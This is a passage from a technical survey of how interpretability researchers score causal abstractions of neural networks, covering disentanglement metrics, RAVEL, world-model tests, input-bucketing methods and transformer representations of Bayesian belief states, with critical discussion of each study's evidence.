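Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, separate these kinds of failure. A researcher trains a predictor of each true variable from all the factors and records how important each factor was to the prediction. Let P with subscripts i and j be the share of factor i's total importance that goes to variable j, out of K variables. The factor's disentanglement is

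$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

A factor's disentanglement is 1 if it helps to predict only one variable and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. If there are two variables and the factor's importance is split 0.9 to 0.1 between them, its disentanglement is 0.53. Completeness applies the same formula to the factors' shares of importance for each variable, and is 1 if only one factor helps to predict that variable. Informativeness measures how good the predictions are. In the experiment with an R² of 1.00, disentanglement was 0.76 and completeness was 0.84.

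Disentanglement and completeness treat duplicate factors and factors that predict nothing differently from precision and recall. If two of six factors are copies of the same variable and share the importance equally, each still has a disentanglement of 1, but the variable's completeness is only 0.61. A factor that predicts nothing has almost no weight in the usual disentanglement average, but it counts as much in alignment precision as any other unmatched factor.

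All of these scores measure what the factors contain. Saulus and colleagues also applied their method to five small networks that decide whether a number is divisible by 6. They expected the networks to check divisibility by 2 and by 3, and included divisibility by 5, 7 and 11 as negative controls. On a version of MCC that allows non-linear relationships, the expected concepts averaged 0.72 and the controls 0.07. One learned factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2.

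The controls make it unlikely that the method would find whatever concept the researchers named. But the task does not need the control concepts, so comparing against them cannot show that the network computes its answer from the two concepts it might need. Divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32, and the researchers note that the networks may use some other strategy that works for numbers up to a million. They did not swap the learned factors in the networks and leave such experiments to future work.

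### Which low-level variables belong to which high-level one

Another line of research scores the map between the two models instead of the factors. In a linear abstraction, each high-level variable is a weighted sum of low-level variables, and the map's support is the set of nonzero weights. In *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024) assumed that both models are linear, that every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, and that effects along different paths do not cancel. They proved that under these conditions no low-level variable can contribute to two high-level ones. The support then divides the relevant low-level variables into separate groups, as constructive abstraction requires.

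Weights estimated from data are almost never exactly zero, so Massidda and colleagues set those below a small threshold to zero. Mistakes at this step can cause errors in later steps. When the method had too few paired observations of the two models, it ruled out causal paths that were in the true low-level graph.

Precision for the support is the share of learned links that are in the true map, and recall is the share of true links that the method learned. These scores count individual links, so they can be high even when no high-level variable has exactly the right group. Suppose twelve low-level variables form two groups of six, and a method puts one of them in the wrong group. Eleven of the twelve links are right, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.92. But neither group is exactly right, so a rule that accepts only exact groups gives a score of 0 out of 2.

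*Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports both the F1 score of the support and a measure of how far the learned weights were from the true ones. With twelve low-level variables and two high-level ones, the methods recovered the correct support, but their weights were far from correct. The researchers had specified in advance which low-level variables belonged to which high-level one, so the perfect F1 score is little evidence that the methods can find the support themselves.

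They made the test harder by withholding some of this information. With four low-level variables and two high-level ones, only one of their three methods consistently returned a valid grouping. They also used brain scans, with 45 regions as the low-level variables and eight functional networks as the high-level ones, and simulated the high-level data from a known map. The best method recovered the right groups when there was little uncertainty about them, but made mistakes when there was more. In each case the known map connects two sets of data, so a high score does not show that a neural network uses the high-level variables.

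### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone

RAVEL tests how well methods separate an entity's attributes by swapping activations rather than measuring correlation. The experimenter uses a method to find a candidate part of the language model's activations for one attribute, such as a city's continent, then copies that part from a prompt about one city into a prompt about another.

RAVEL gives each proposal two scores. "Cause" is the share of swaps after which the target attribute takes the source's value, and "isolate" is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. If the target is the continent, the base is Paris and the source is Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Asia after the swap but still name French as its language. The method's overall score is the average of the two.

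Both scores are needed because copying the entire vector will often change the continent but is likely to change the language too, while copying a direction that the model does not use changes neither. The scores resemble recall and precision in that one penalises missing the variable and the other penalises including too much, although RAVEL counts successful swaps rather than matched factors. Using both also detects an error that a test of one variable can miss, since a subspace that contains both continent and language could score perfectly on questions about continents.

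### Testing the model's states from outputs alone

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, developed scores that need only a network's outputs. These scores can be used when researchers cannot examine the network's activations or have no proposal for where its variables are. The high-level model is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and a rule for how each new symbol changes the state. For directions through a city, a state is roughly the current junction and the destination, and the symbols are turns.

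The scores compare which continuations the network allows after different sequences. A network allows a continuation if it gives each symbol in it a probability above some threshold. The compression score uses pairs of sequences that lead to the same state. For example, if two routes to the same destination have reached the same junction, the same continuations are legal after both. The network fails if it allows a continuation after one route but not the other.

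The distinction scores use pairs of sequences that lead to different states. For each pair, the researchers look for the shortest continuations that separate the two states, meaning they are legal from one and illegal from the other. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that also separate the states in the network's outputs. Distinction precision is the share of the network's separating continuations that are correct. Suppose four continuations truly separate two junctions, and the network has three separating continuations, two of them correct. Its recall is 2/4 and its precision is 2/3.

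Both tests are harder to pass than a check that the next symbol is legal. Many junctions allow the same turns, so a network can nearly always propose a legal one without tracking its position. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan and found networks that almost always gave legal turns but did poorly on compression and distinction. When the researchers forced detours, these networks often failed to reach the destination.

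The compression and distinction scores test whether the network's outputs are consistent with the states of the high-level model, so a good result would not show how the network keeps track of its position. It could have one variable for the junction, or several partial records that together always give the right answer. Only a test inside the network can show which parts represent those states.

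### Knowing the mechanism before checking the score

When a network trained on simulated data gets a recall of 6/7, it may not compute the missing variable, or it may compute it in a form that the score does not recognise. Knowing the graph that generated the data is not enough to tell which is true, because a network can predict the data well without reproducing that graph. Young and colleagues proved that the best possible RINN reproduces the identifiable part of the graph, but the proof relies on ten assumptions, including that the best possible weights give the simplest adequate graph. They only conjecture that the result extends to the networks that training finds in practice.

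To check a score, researchers need networks whose mechanism they know, such as the InterpBench transformers, where a strict form of interchange intervention training fixed the location of each variable. A method produces a false positive if it reports that a part of the network with no assigned variable is responsible for the answer, and a false negative if it misses a variable.

The same networks could show which scores wrongly reward unused information. Training penalises an unassigned part of the network only if it affects the output, so that part may still hold a copy of a variable. A correlation-based score could count the copy as a match, but a swap-based test should reject it.

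InterpBench is less useful for checking how a score handles cases where the network uses duplicated or split variables, because its training assigns each variable a location in advance and discourages other parts of the network from affecting the answer. Testing those cases would require networks trained to use two copies of a variable, or to spread one over several parts, in known locations.

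## Algorithms that fit a network on only some inputs

Two very different networks can both have an IIA of 80%. Suppose a researcher swaps a variable between all pairs of 1,000 inputs. In one network, every swap has a 20% chance of failing, so the high-level model is slightly wrong everywhere. In the other, the high-level model is exactly right for 894 of the inputs, and a swap succeeds only if the base and the source are both among them. This also gives an IIA of about 80%, because 0.894 squared is 0.80. The high-level model is useless for the other 106 inputs, on which the network may follow some other algorithm.

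The clique search used on the MQNLI networks could distinguish these cases. It would find a set of 894 inputs with no failed swaps in the second network, but the largest such set in the first would have only about 20 inputs, because the failures are scattered over all the inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, considered that search too rigid because a single failed swap breaks a clique. They allow a chosen share of failures and try to explain the leftover inputs with other high-level models.

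### Letting the input choose the model

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, to add three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then wrote seven high-level models, each with one intermediate variable P. In three of them P is one of the three numbers, in another three it is the sum of two of them, and in the seventh it is the sum of all three. The researchers call the seventh model trivial because it does not describe how the network reaches the total.

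Pîslar and colleagues used DAS to look for each P in every layer. Up to layer 4, they could swap X, Y and Z separately. At layer 11, they could swap only the total. Between those layers, every model except the trivial one had an intermediate IIA, and the models for Z and for X + Y scored highest. GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right, so it can combine X with Y before it reaches Z, which probably explains why X + Y scored higher than the other pairs. They concluded that the middle layers hold different quantities for different inputs.

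A combined model states this as a hypothesis. It divides the inputs into groups Δ₁ to Δ_k, one for each simple model, and switches on a model's variable only for inputs in its group:

$$P_j(x) = \begin{cases} f_j(x) & \text{if } x \in \Delta_j\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here f_j is the j-th model's rule for its variable, and ∅ means the variable has no value. In the paper's illustration, the network adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is from 4 to 6, and sums all three at once if X is larger. For (X, Y, Z) = (2, 5, 7), the combined model computes 2 + 5 = 7 and then 7 + 7 = 14, and for (5, 5, 7) it computes 5 + 7 = 12 and then 5 + 12 = 17.

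The method learns the groups from the results of swaps and keeps the alignments that DAS found for the separate models. For each simple model, the researchers draw a graph of the inputs like the one in the MQNLI study, but with weighted lines: 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it fails in both. The IIA within a set of inputs S is the average weight,

$$\mathrm{IIA}(S) = \frac{2}{|S|\,(|S|-1)}\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S} w_{ij}.$$

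The researcher chooses a minimum IIA, λ, and the method then assigns inputs greedily:

1. For each model, sort the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are in its graph.
2. Add inputs to the model's set in that order for as long as the set's IIA stays at or above λ.
3. Give the model with the largest set those inputs, remove them from all the graphs, and repeat with the inputs that remain.
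4. When no model can take any more inputs, assign the rest to the trivial model.

The paper gives a small example with eight inputs, two models and λ = 0.4. The first model's graph has an IIA of only 8/28, or 0.29, over all eight inputs, but 0.45 over five of them. The second model's graph has no lines between the other three inputs, so they go to the trivial model. The combined model therefore explains five of the eight inputs.

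Pîslar and colleagues call that share the strength of a hypothesis and measure its faithfulness with IIA. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning them all to one informative model gives full strength but usually lower faithfulness. IIA for a combined model covers only swaps between inputs in the same group, because a group's variable has no value on inputs from other groups.

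### Coverage against faithfulness

In layer 7 of the addition network, the combination of all the models explained the most inputs when λ was 0.9 or higher. At 0.8, combining models no longer helped.

The second task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". Each expression joins two truth values with "and" or "or" and can have a "not" before each value and before the bracket, which gives 64 possible inputs. GPT-2 small again learned to answer all of them correctly. The network could evaluate the bracket first and then apply the outer "not", or it could first move the outer "not" inside the bracket, which turns the example into "X or not Y". The researchers wrote a one-variable model for each step of both algorithms and analysed layer 10.

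X′ is the value of X after its own optional "not", and V is its value after the outer "not" as well. With λ = 1, no single model in these comparisons explained more than 50% of the inputs. Together, the models for X and X′ explained 75%, and the models for V and for the operator in front of X explained 88%. With λ = 0.8, each model explained every input on its own, although the models came from two different algorithms.

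These shares are less impressive next to those of a location that has no influence on the answer. The value of X′ differs between base and source in about half of all swaps, and it matters to the answer for half of the bases, so only a quarter of the swaps should change the answer. An inert location therefore has an IIA of about 75%, just below the threshold of 0.8. With λ = 1, it still passes every swap among the 32 inputs for which X′ is true, because none of those swaps should change the answer. Those inputs make up 50% of the total. A second model, for X, can then cover 16 of the remaining 32 inputs in the same way, which brings the share to 75%.

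So a search that gives each model one group of inputs could report 50% for one model and 75% for two even if the network used neither variable at that location. The 88% result is better evidence, because two models aligned with inert locations could reach at most 75% there too.

### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, start from a single imperfect alignment and ask what distinguishes the inputs on which it works. Their procedure has four steps:

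1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap can't be blamed on an ordinary mistake.
2. Find an alignment for a high-level variable, using DAS or by swapping whole vectors. The procedure is most useful if the IIA is above chance but far from perfect.
3. Swap the variable between all pairs of sampled inputs and join two inputs if the swap succeeds in both directions. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are joined. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely joined. The largest group found becomes a bucket. The researcher can repeat the search on the remaining inputs, and whatever is left at the end forms the last bucket.
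4. Train a classifier to predict the bucket of new inputs, either from features that a person has labelled or from sparse autoencoder features of the network's activations.

The search in step 3 accepts only groups with an IIA of at least 98%, so a high IIA inside one of those buckets is not a new finding. The informative results are which inputs are grouped together, how the leftover bucket behaves, and what happens when the base and source inputs come from different buckets.

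### Splitting one variable into two

The first task shows how these results can improve a high-level model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on six-token inputs to compute

$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3,$$

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and each of o₁, o₂ and o₃ says whether a particular pair of tokens is equal or unequal. The network answered 99.7% of test inputs correctly. The researchers pretended to know nothing about the formula and began with a high-level model whose only variable was the answer, o₅. DAS found a near-perfect alignment at the end of the input, as expected, and another with an IIA of about 0.78 at an earlier token in layer 7.

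Swaps at the earlier location sorted the inputs into two buckets, with high IIA within each bucket and low IIA between them. o₁ ∧ o₂ was always false in one bucket and always true in the other. The researchers therefore replaced the variable o₅ with o₃ and a new variable, o₄ = o₁ ∧ o₂.

The buckets would take this form if the earlier location held only o₃. When o₄ is false for both inputs, o₅ equals o₃, so copying o₃ has the same effect as copying o₅. When o₄ is true for both, the answer is true before and after any swap. When o₄ differs, the swap gives the predicted answer half the time. Since o₄ is true for a quarter of inputs, 3/8 of all swaps are between buckets, and half of those fail, which gives an IIA of 13/16, or 0.81. This is close to the observed 0.78. A separate search for o₃ also found it at the same token and layer.

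The perfect score in the second bucket provides no evidence, because a location with no influence would also get one. Swaps within the first bucket cannot show whether the location holds o₃ or o₅. A discussion of the online post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* concerns a similar problem, in a network whose two inputs are always equal. One participant would accept an explanation that holds only for such inputs, provided it states this condition. The other view is that an explanation that fails on unequal inputs is wrong about the mechanism even when the inputs are equal. The logic task favours the second view, because only the swaps between buckets showed that o₅ was the wrong variable for that location.

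Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure on o₄, which aligned near-perfectly at a later token and partially at an earlier one. The buckets for the partial alignment differed in o₁. Two passes recovered the whole formula from the answer alone. The researchers conclude that the network uses this formula and not the equivalent (o₁ ∨ o₃) ∧ (o₂ ∨ o₃). The near-perfect alignment for o₄ supports this conclusion, but they searched only for o₁ to o₄, not for the two variables that the other formula would need.

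### Positions in a list and languages of cities

The second task used Gemma-2 2B. Each prompt lists ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis, from earlier work by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, is that the network finds the position of the right statement in the list and then looks up the person at that position. If so, copying the position from a source prompt should make the network name the person at that position in the base prompt.

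Li and colleagues swapped the whole layer-15 vector at the last token of the question for every pair among 512 prompts. Only 24% of pairs were interchangeable in both directions. The main bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the other bucket of questions about the six in between. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found by hand that the hypothesis works at the ends of the list and fails in the middle. The procedure recovered this pattern without position being specified in advance.

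For the third task, which came from RAVEL, the researchers used a version of DAS meant to change a city's language in Llama-3.1 8B without changing its other attributes. On held-out swaps the IIA was 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were interchangeable. The search found one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. The other cities formed a bucket with a very low IIA.

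Li and colleagues interpret this as a subspace that separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general. A subspace with no influence on the answer could also explain the scores. Swapping the language between two cities that share it should change nothing, so such a subspace would pass every swap within the English bucket and within the Spanish one, and fail whenever the languages differ. The MQNLI study's rule that at least one swap should change the answer would have rejected both buckets.

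### Choosing inputs after seeing the scores

Both methods select inputs because their swaps succeeded, so they risk making a poor hypothesis look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) discusses the general problem of testing many candidates and reporting the best. An ordinary confidence interval for the best candidate's score is too optimistic. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. With 1,000 independent swaps, Asiaee's basic 95% interval extends 4.3 percentage points to either side of the score, or 5.8 points after a choice among 20 candidates.

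Asiaee also stresses that a score applies only to the stated distribution of inputs and interventions. In one test, a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits scored 0.98 when each coordinate had a 10% chance of being swapped and 0.56 when the chance was 50%. Dropping inputs similarly changes the claim. A high IIA for the hypothesis that a network looks up people by position for the first three statements and the last is no evidence that it does so in general.

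Pîslar and colleagues built the graphs for their two tasks from every possible input, so a correction for sampling would not help, and there are no unseen inputs for a further test. Their results lack a comparison with an inert location and a rule, set in advance, for which inputs belong to which model. Without such a rule, the groups of inputs may only reflect which swaps happened to work.

Li and colleagues use classifiers to decide which inputs belong in the main bucket, and test them on new inputs. In the position task, a classifier given only the statement's position put positions 1, 2, 3 and 10 in the main bucket. Among the new prompts it assigned there, IIA was 90%, and 81% of pairs were interchangeable. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features reached 98% and 97%. A classifier can raise both figures by accepting fewer prompts, so a fair comparison also requires the share of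 prompts each one accepted. Each result is strong evidence for the restricted hypothesis, because most swaps between these four positions should change the answer, and swaps at a location that has no effect on the output would leave it unchanged.

The same check is weaker in the other two tasks. In the logic task, classifiers trained on the truth values and on sparse autoencoder features could both predict the buckets of new inputs, and they largely agreed. This shows the buckets follow a real difference between inputs, but not that the aligned location has any influence within them. In the language task, the classifier assigned 90% of new cities to the right bucket. Since the buckets are languages, it could do this just by recognising where English and Spanish are spoken.

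Li and colleagues note that their method needs a task and a candidate alignment to start from, so they describe it as a structured search through possible programs and not as a general solution to interpretability. They also note that their hypotheses were simple, mostly with one variable at a time. If several variables interact, each imperfect alignment adds failures, and large buckets with a high IIA may be hard to find. The number of swaps is another obstacle. It grows with the square of the number of inputs, and 512 prompts already require more than 260,000 swaps.

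## Bayesian beliefs about hidden Markov processes in transformers

When the high-level model is a Bayesian calculation, its intermediate variable can be a probability distribution instead of a truth value or a digit. Since 2024, several groups have trained small transformers on sequences that follow known random rules. Because the rules are known, the groups can calculate the exact posterior after every token and compare it with what the network computes. Most of their evidence comes from output accuracy and regressions on activations, not from swapping activations.

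### Updating a belief by hand

A hidden Markov process moves at random between states that an observer can't see, with each next state depending only on the current one, and emits a visible token at each step. Mess3, a common example in these studies, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

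An observer who knows these rules can keep a belief state, the posterior distribution over the hidden state given the tokens so far. Let η(s) be the current probability of state s, and let T with the superscript x and subscripts s and s′ be the probability that the process moves from s to s′ and emits x. Summing over s gives the joint probability of the new state and the token. Dividing by the total probability of the token gives the new belief:

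$$\eta'(s') = \frac{\sum_s \eta(s)\,T^{(x)}_{s,s'}}{\sum_{s,s''} \eta(s)\,T^{(x)}_{s,s''}}.$$

Before any token, each state has probability 1/3. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The process may change state before the second token, so the belief becomes (0.7725, 0.1138, 0.1138). Suppose the second token is B. The three states emit B with probabilities 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075, and multiplying the belief by these probabilities gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. Dividing each by their sum, 0.1632, gives a new belief of (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

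We can draw a belief about three states as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves every point in the triangle to a new position in it. Repeating the three possible moves produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself. Researchers can look for this detailed shape in a network's activations.

### Fitting a map from activations to beliefs

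Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next Mess3 token from at most ten tokens of context. The network never received the hidden states. The researchers then ran it on every possible input and recorded its residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. They calculated the exact belief b for each input and used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that minimise

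$$\sum_i \big\| b_i - (W a_i + c) \big\|^2,$$

where a is the vector of 64 activations. The fitted map revealed a plane in the last layer's activations on which the inputs formed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004.

A good fit could have a trivial explanation. A belief state is a function of the input, so a network that merely stored the tokens would contain everything needed to calculate it. A linear map can do less of that calculation than a more flexible probe, but it can do some. The researchers ran three controls:

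- They repeated the regression at several points in training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved. An untrained network receives the same tokens, so this is the best control against a belief that comes free with the input.
- They fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, with similar error. The map had therefore not memorised individual inputs.
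- They shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, and the fitted map then sent every input to the centre of the triangle. This shows that the regression can't draw a fractal from arbitrary labels. It doesn't rule out the trivial explanation, because shuffled beliefs no longer depend on the tokens in any simple way.

A regression on the tokens themselves would be another useful control, since it would show how much of the fit requires a network.

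For Mess3, the correct predictions also determine the belief. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first state, and the same formula relates each other token to its corresponding state. Any network that predicts well must therefore encode the belief in some form in its last layer. The regression also shows that this form is linear.

The second process, Random-Random-XOR, emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and then starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but a predictor has to remember the first bit to get the third one right. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle can reach 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token.

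No single layer represented all these beliefs well, but a regression on the activations of all layers together recovered them well. Distances between pairs of beliefs in the fitted map followed the exact distances with an R² of 0.95, but followed distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. This is good evidence that the network keeps information it doesn't need for predicting the next token. But joining the layers gives the regression many more activations, including early ones that are still close to the raw tokens, so the trivial explanation is harder to dismiss. The regression error did fall during training for this process too.

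Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore does not require a linear representation, and finding one in a trained transformer is an empirical result about what training produces. Shai and colleagues also write that they did not directly test whether the network uses its beliefs to carry out Bayesian updating.

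### How attention approximates the update

The exact update is recursive, because each belief depends on the one before. Attention works on all positions in parallel, and adds up a contribution from each earlier token using weights that can't be negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what a transformer with a single layer does instead. They proposed that attention computes

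$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\Big(\Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \pi\Big),$$

where π is the belief before any tokens, S with the subscript d is the hidden state at position d, and Z with the subscript s is the token at position s. Each token adds its own correction, calculated as if nobody had seen the others.

For the sequence A, B in the example above, the correction from A is (0.439, −0.220, −0.220) and the correction from B is (−0.258, 0.517, −0.258). Adding both to the starting belief gives (0.514, 0.630, −0.145). The third entry is negative, so the result can't be a belief state, though it correctly makes the second state the most likely. The layer's second component, a small feedforward network (MLP) that works on each position separately, then has to map this result to something close to the exact belief of (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

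The formula predicts how attention fades with distance. If the process moves to each other state with probability x, a token's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. With x = 0.15, a token one place back keeps 55% of its influence and a token three places back keeps 17%. The attention weights in the trained networks followed this pattern and hardly depended on which tokens were present. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the formula, and after the MLP they formed a different one that matched the exact beliefs. The formula fitted best when each state emitted its own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the fit gradually worsened outside that range.

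If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. The process then leaves its state so often that a token is evidence against the state associated with that token one step later, and for it two steps later. A single attention head, which computes one set of weights, can't produce these alternating signs. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. With two heads, one supplied the positive contributions and the other the negative ones, and the predicted geometry appeared.

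This is stronger evidence than a regression on activations alone, because the theory predicted how particular components would behave and when one attention head would not be enough. However, the embeddings at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction from the prediction, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why.

Their account also limits which high-level model such a network can implement. In the recursive model, changing one belief changes all later ones. Suppose the sequence is A, B and we replace the belief after A with (0.075, 0.85, 0.075), the belief we would have if the first token were B. The belief after the second token then becomes (0.013, 0.975, 0.013), and the probability that the next token is B rises from 0.50 to 0.76.

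In a transformer with one layer, the same replacement after attention can't change any later prediction, because attention at later positions reads only the original embeddings. So the network can represent the exact belief at every position without implementing the recursive update, and the regression would fit equally well whether or not it implements the update. In a deeper transformer, later layers could read beliefs from earlier positions, and only the replacement would show whether they do.

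### One belief for each hidden factor

With more hidden variables, a complete belief soon becomes very large. Suppose two independent hidden variables each have two states. A joint belief assigns a probability to each of the four combinations, which takes three free numbers because the four must add up to 1. If the variables also remain independent given the tokens, two numbers are enough, one for each variable, since multiplying them recovers the rest. For N factors whose beliefs have d₁ to d_N components, the two representations need

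$$\prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{N}(d_n - 1)$$

dimensions respectively.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer learns a joint or a factored representation. They ran five independent processes, three copies of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk, a generalised hidden Markov process. Each process emitted a sub-token, and each combination of five sub-tokens became one of 432 arbitrary tokens. The network saw only these tokens, so it had to infer the five factors from patterns in the sequences. Each factor's belief has three components, so a joint representation needs 242 dimensions and a factored one needs 10.

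The researchers fitted linear maps from the activations to the five beliefs and recovered all of them. This didn't show whether the representation was joint or factored, because a joint representation also contains each separate belief. So they counted how many dimensions account for 95% of the variance in the activations. They predicted that a joint representation would need 135 and a factored one 10, and the trained network used 11.

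They also predicted that the factors would occupy perpendicular subspaces. To find each factor's subspace, they varied that factor's sub-tokens while holding the other four factors' fixed. The separate subspaces had 14 dimensions in total, while the combined data needed 12, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly. In an untrained network, the subspaces overlapped heavily.

The count of dimensions is more informative than the regression because it covers everything that varies strongly in the layer, whereas a regression finds only one variable. But the remaining 5% of the variance could still affect the output.

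The result is less surprising because the network in the main figures was only 120 dimensions wide, which left no room for a joint representation. The larger network, which was 480 dimensions wide, is a more relevant test, and it gave similar results.

A factored representation also suits the output layer. When the factors are independent, the probability of a token is the product of five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A transformer's output layer can produce such sums directly from its last activations. Three of the factors have three sub-tokens and two have four, so 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions are enough for perfect predictions. Shai and colleagues note that in these processes each factor's belief corresponds one-to-one with its next sub-token probabilities. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a factored belief from a factored prediction.

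In a second experiment, the researchers replaced each token with a random one with probability ε, without marking the replacements. If one sub-token looks implausible, the whole token is more likely to be random, so the other four sub-tokens also become weaker evidence. Beliefs about the factors are then correlated, and a factored representation loses that correlation.

For every value of ε, the activations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed at about 10 when ε was small, but slowly expanded when it was larger as the network learned to use the correlations. The researchers conclude that transformers have a bias towards factored representations. The result shows that training finds a factored representation early even when it isn't optimal, though this may be an example of a broader tendency to learn strong, simple patterns first.

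The study manipulated inputs and training data but did not swap activations. A direct test would replace the activations in one factor's two dimensions with those from another input. If the network uses the factors separately, this should change its predictions for that factor's sub-tokens but not for those of the other four factors, much as RAVEL requires for the attributes of a city.

### Four architectures on exact Bayesian tasks

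Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, relied mainly on outputs. They built four tasks with exact solutions and so many possible cases that a network could not memorise them:

- In the bijection task, a secret rule pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one to one. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. The correct answer gives equal probability to every unused output.
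- In the hidden Markov task, each sequence comes from a new random process with five states and five tokens. A header at the start gives the probabilities that define the process.
- In the regression task, the network sees six noisy examples of a linear function with three unknown weights and predicts a distribution for a new point.
- In the associative recall task, it sees pairs of cues and targets and must name the target for a given cue.

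For the first two tasks, the main score compares entropies. The entropy of a distribution measures its uncertainty in bits:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

The error is the average absolute difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and that of the exact Bayesian answer. A network can match this entropy and still predict the wrong outputs. With eight outputs left in the bijection task, for example, the correct entropy is 3 bits, but a network that spread its probability evenly over eight outputs already used would also score 3 bits, even though none of them could be correct. The researchers therefore also compared the full distributions and found close agreement. But two of their figures for the hidden Markov task can't both be right. They report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats, which allows an average total variation distance of at most about 0.007,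 but they report a distance of 0.018.

The best transformers had an entropy error of 0.003 bits on the bijection task and 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov task. The hidden Markov transformer had trained on sequences with 20 prediction positions, and its error rose smoothly to 0.029 bits at 50. Its error hardly changed after the researchers relabelled the hidden states.

They then compared transformers with an LSTM, Mamba and a plain MLP. The LSTM and Mamba both have a fixed-size memory, but in Mamba each input controls more directly what the memory keeps. The MLP had no attention or memory and received the whole context at once.

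| Network | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden Markov error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with three abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, updating a belief as a hidden state changes, and retrieving a stored item by its content. On their account, transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two, LSTMs have only the first, and MLPs have none. They compared only the transformer and the MLP on the regression task, where the transformer diverged from the exact answer by 0.034 nats and the MLP by 0.22 nats.

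The table's ranking on the hidden Markov task is less secure than it looks, because it depends on which transformer is compared with Mamba. The transformer in the table has about 650 times the error of another transformer, whose error is 0.000075 bits. The researchers describe the one in the table as smaller, but both have about 2.7 million parameters. Mamba's error is half that of the transformer in the table but more than 300 times that of the other.

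The LSTM tested by Agarwal and colleagues may have failed because it could not read the rules of the process from the header, where they change with every sequence. LSTMs can learn to carry a belief forward when the rules stay the same. In their 2026 study, Shai and colleagues trained LSTMs on their five combined processes and could read all five beliefs linearly from the activations, and those beliefs also change with the hidden state. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to what LSTMs learned under their training procedure.

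Low error on new processes is strong evidence that the transformer computes the right function, since no table could store the answers, but it doesn't show which intermediate variables the network uses. A network could solve the bijection task by keeping a list of used outputs, without representing a distribution until the last step. For the hidden Markov task, the paper is inconsistent about whether the network predicts the next token or the hidden state. If it predicts the hidden state, training taught it the belief directly, and finding that belief inside the network would be less surprising.

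The researchers also intervened by removing parts of the networks. Removing any one layer of the bijection transformer raised its error more than tenfold, and removing one head in the first layer did more damage than removing any other head. A variant of the hidden Markov transformer trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 positions but 1.79 bits at 50. These experiments show which parts the computation depends on but, like attribution scores, they don't show what those parts represent.

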